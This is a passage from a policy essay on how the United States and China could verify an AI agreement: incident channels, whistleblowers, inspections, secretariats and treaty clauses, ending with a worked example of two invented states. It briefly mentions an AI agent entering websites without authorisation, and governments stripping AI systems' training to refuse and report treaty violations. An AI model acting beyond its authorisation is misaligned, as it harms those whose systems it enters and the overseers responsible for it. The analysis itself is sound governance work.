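Proposals for incident reporting are older than the current talks. In 2023 OpenAI and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on how governments and companies could reduce the risk of conflict over AI. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists crisis hotlines and incident sharing among the participants' suggestions. The United States and China announced a channel of this kind in 2026, but EconoTimes reported that November that they had not said who would staff it.

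They have not published a threshold for using it either. Specialists interviewed by VOA suggested several. Paul Triolo suggested that an AI agent's unauthorised entry into websites or other online resources in either country should trigger a report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo's test is easier to apply, because a break-in leaves traces and nobody has to estimate the damage, but it could produce a great many reports. Chan's would take up less of officials' time, but they would report an incident only after it had done serious harm. The governments could combine the two by reporting break-ins to technical staff and serious harm to ministers.

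A government with something to hide would report late, or describe a runaway system as an ordinary software fault or the work of criminals, so the other side would need a right to ask questions. Scher and colleagues set deadlines of 36 hours to acknowledge a question about compliance and five days to answer it, and these would suit questions about incidents too. The Soviet story that infected meat caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak survived for more than a decade partly because nobody could insist on better answers.

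### Company staff who report violations

Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, OpenAI credited 287 contributors to its model GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. Builders, electricians and suppliers would also know about a hidden data centre.

These people need a safe way to talk. Encrypted messages are little help to an engineer whose office has cameras and whose computer the state may have tampered with. The same paper therefore proposes that relevant employees regularly visit a nearby office secured by the other side. If everyone goes and stays equally long, the employer cannot tell who reported something. There, employees could read the parts of the declaration about their own work and say whether they are accurate. An engineer unaware of a violation might still notice that a project was missing from it.

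Scher and colleagues would cancel any confidentiality contract that forbade an employee to report a violation, protect the employee's family, and require governments to offer asylum and safe travel. They would treat retaliation as a breach of the agreement. Governments would also have to agree on what an employee may disclose, and a general description of the violation should be enough. Without an agreed limit, an American who spoke to Chinese officials, or a Chinese engineer who spoke to Americans, might be charged with espionage.

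Financial rewards could encourage informants to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, awarded informants about $600 million in 2023. Rewards might also encourage false accusations, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests paying only after a report has been independently confirmed. Scher and colleagues warn that governments may see such payments as bribes to betray one's country.

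*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. A government could probably open an office and pass a law in that time, but it is harder to predict whether a frightened engineer would trust either. Pasechnik and Alibekov told foreign governments about the Soviet biological weapons programme only after they had escaped it.

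A government trying to hide a violation would use a small, closely watched team and tell each member as little as possible. This will become easier as AI systems take over more of the programming. One proposal is to train those systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove that training, but the people who removed it would also be potential witnesses.

### National laws with penalties

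Scher and colleagues propose that each country set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers, stay in touch with those whose work comes close to the limits, and punish violations. Such an agency could uncover a company that was cheating without its government's knowledge. A criminal ban would also give employees a lawful reason to refuse an order to do banned work.

The law would do much less if the government itself were cheating. The government could exempt its military laboratories or decline to prosecute. Other governments could read the statute but would find it hard to tell whether anyone enforced it, although published court cases and company fines would give some indication. Many parties to the Biological Weapons Convention went decades without passing the laws it required, so an AI agreement should take effect for a country only after that country's law is in force.

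### A permanent secretariat

An AI agreement would need people to read the declarations, staff the incident channel and update the definitions. The draft treaty gives this work to a technical body with divisions for tracking chips, controlling research and collecting information. The body's director-general would serve a four-year term, renewable once, and could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China, the first members of the body's governing council, both approved it.

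A secretariat can notice patterns that officials working separately would miss, such as a rise in a country's chip purchases that is not followed by any newly declared training. A hostile government could obstruct it by withholding contributions, appointing weak staff or vetoing its recommendations. The biological convention's support unit, which has four posts and no authority to analyse returns, shows how little a secretariat can do if its members want it to be weak.

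Governments can train verification staff before there is a treaty. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop technical verification skills together.

### Investigation after an accusation

Governments that reject routine inspections may still accept an inspection to investigate a specific allegation. Investigators could count chips, question staff, and compare a data centre's power records with the work its operator claimed to be doing. A guilty government would use any delay to erase files and move the finished model elsewhere, which takes far less time than removing the chips.

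Scher and colleagues allow for this by requiring access within 24 hours of a decision to investigate, while the other side watches the site and checks people and vehicles that leave. But the decision requires consensus in the governing council, so the United States and China could each block an investigation on its own territory, just as the Soviet Union could have blocked one at the Security Council.

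Two countries cannot settle by majority vote whether one of them should be investigated. Each could instead have the right to investigate the other a fixed number of times a year, with no veto for the accused. Refusing an investigation would itself breach the agreement, even if nobody learned what was at the site. If an incident crossed a border, investigators could start with the victim's computers, much as Meselson's team traced the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak without help from anyone inside the military site.

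### Open use of national intelligence

States will spy on one another's AI projects whatever they sign, but an agreement can make some of that spying legitimate. Scher and colleagues borrow two promises from the 1972 American–Soviet treaty on missile defences. Each side agrees not to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of monitoring, and not to deliberately hide things from them. Under the second promise, disguising a data centre's cooling equipment would be a violation whatever the chips inside were doing, so the accuser would have less to prove.

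Intelligence could also support the other tools. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies, and that smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other. A cheating country would respond by building underground, looking for informers and calling any published evidence a forgery. The accuser might have to reveal a source to be believed, so governments often keep such evidence secret. In 1984 the United States was right about the Soviet biological programme but could not prove it to everyone else.

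### Sign first or verify first

Some specialists would rather not sign anything until reliable checks exist. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification technology would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could get round monitoring devices in or beside AI chips.

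Waiting also has drawbacks. Scher and colleagues point out that chips will spread, governments may build secret data centres, and once a dangerous model is trained, controls will be needed on its use as well as on further training. In the meantime, governments would have no rule to break, and there would be little reason for a taboo to develop.

AI Frontiers argues that two willing governments could immediately place inspectors inside each other's AI companies, with permission to read internal messages, code and records of computing use. This would avoid the technical delay, but governments would have to accept far more intrusion than they have so far. In an online discussion of the essay, one reader objected that classified sites would stay closed and that security agencies would resist.

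The case for signing first rests on the hope that a modest agreement will grow. Shoker and colleagues thought voluntary measures could "start small" and turn into formal rules. War on the Rocks notes that European governments repeatedly expanded the confidence-building measures they had agreed at Helsinki in 1975, most recently in 2011. Recent talks on AI also give the idea some support. When Americans and Chinese met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and complained about export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the Chinese tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two governments still reached their unverified understanding on nuclear weapons that November. The understanding didn't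 lead to much at first, because the next administration showed little interest in continuing the talks.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of signing a treaty before agreeing on inspections. Half a century later, its members are still discussing whether to negotiate them, because any member can block consensus. The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, strengthened the checks on a nuclear treaty after signing it. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and both said they would respect the limit while the treaty awaited ratification. In their Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990, after the two sides had negotiated stronger checks.

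The difference may be that the Americans were holding back ratification, so a Soviet government that wanted the treaty in force had a reason to negotiate. The biological convention, however, was already in force when its members began serious work on inspections, so a government that disliked inspections lost nothing by refusing them. Even the successful case took sixteen years, which is too long for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

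Signing before verification is in place is therefore reasonable for promises that are easy to keep, such as testing models or reporting accidents, provided that refusing later checks has consequences. For a halt to frontier training, the risk of being the only one to comply seems too great. To shorten the wait, IFP suggests using the existing dialogue between Washington and Beijing to prepare verification measures now.

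### Clauses that force a later decision

A promise to keep negotiating is not enough. In Article IX of the Biological Weapons Convention, the parties agreed to continue talks on banning chemical weapons but set no deadline. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature only in 1993, twenty-one years after the biological one.

Majority voting would stop a single government from blocking new checks. It worked for the chemical weapons treaty when members voted to let its staff name those responsible for attacks in Syria. But neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries vote inspectors into its laboratories. The draft AI treaty has a review conference every three years, but its governing council can amend the text only by consensus, so one government could still block a change however often members met.

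An expiry date gives members a reason to act, because the agreement ends unless everyone renews it. It can also end an agreement that is still useful. New START expired in February 2026, while relations between its two members were at their worst. Scher and colleagues prefer unlimited duration, presumably because they think a lapse would restart the race to superintelligence.

The parties could instead set a date for adding checks and state what happens if they miss it. For example, checks drafted by the secretariat could apply automatically unless all parties vote against them. A government that wanted to stop the checks would then need every other party to agree, whereas under consensus it could block them alone. States might refuse to sign such a clause, but they would at least have to refuse openly and at the start.

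A milder penalty is a right to withdraw if the checks are not in place by the deadline. Most arms treaties allow withdrawal only when "extraordinary events" threaten a country's supreme interests, so a country that leaves is in effect accusing others or admitting alarm. Withdrawing under a specific right would be less dramatic, so the threat to do it would be more believable. A government might block the checks and then use their absence as an excuse to leave, so the agreement could reserve the right for parties that had accepted the secretariat's proposal.

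### An example with two states

Suppose that two invented countries, Aland and Beland, agree that their companies must test every large new model for dangerous abilities before using it. They refuse routine inspections and sign a short text:

1. Each government declares large training runs thirty days in advance, with the tests it plans. Named analysts on the other side read the declarations, and questions must be answered within five days.
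2. Twice a year, 200 AI company employees from each country, chosen by the other side, attend private interviews. Both countries protect anyone who reports a violation and offer asylum.
3. Each side may demand three investigations a year, with access within 24 hours. Refusal is a breach.
4. The agreement ends after two years unless both sides have accepted technical checks, which a joint panel of engineers must propose after eighteen months.

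Beland then trains an untested model in a declared data centre and labels the work weather simulation. Suppose Aland's analysts have a 20 per cent chance of noticing something odd, and the interviews have a 30 per cent chance of producing a report. If these chances are independent, Aland has a 44 per cent chance of at least one warning (1 − 0.8 × 0.7). If an investigation then confirms the violation 70 per cent of the time, the overall chance of exposure is about 31 per cent. That might discourage Beland from skipping inconvenient tests, but it is far below the 75 per cent needed in the earlier example of a government strongly tempted to build frontier AI.

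Beland could lower its risk of exposure by moving the work to a hidden site with thirty trusted engineers. The declarations would then contain no sign of it. If the chance of a report from staff fell to 5 per cent, the chance of exposure would be only 3.5 per cent. But hiding the site would take time and money, and few governments would do that to avoid a few weeks of testing.

After eighteen months the engineers propose monitoring devices for large data centres, and Beland rejects them. The agreement expires six months later. By then Aland has spent two years testing its models, which it had good reason to do anyway. If the agreement had required a halt instead, Aland might have fallen behind in that time.
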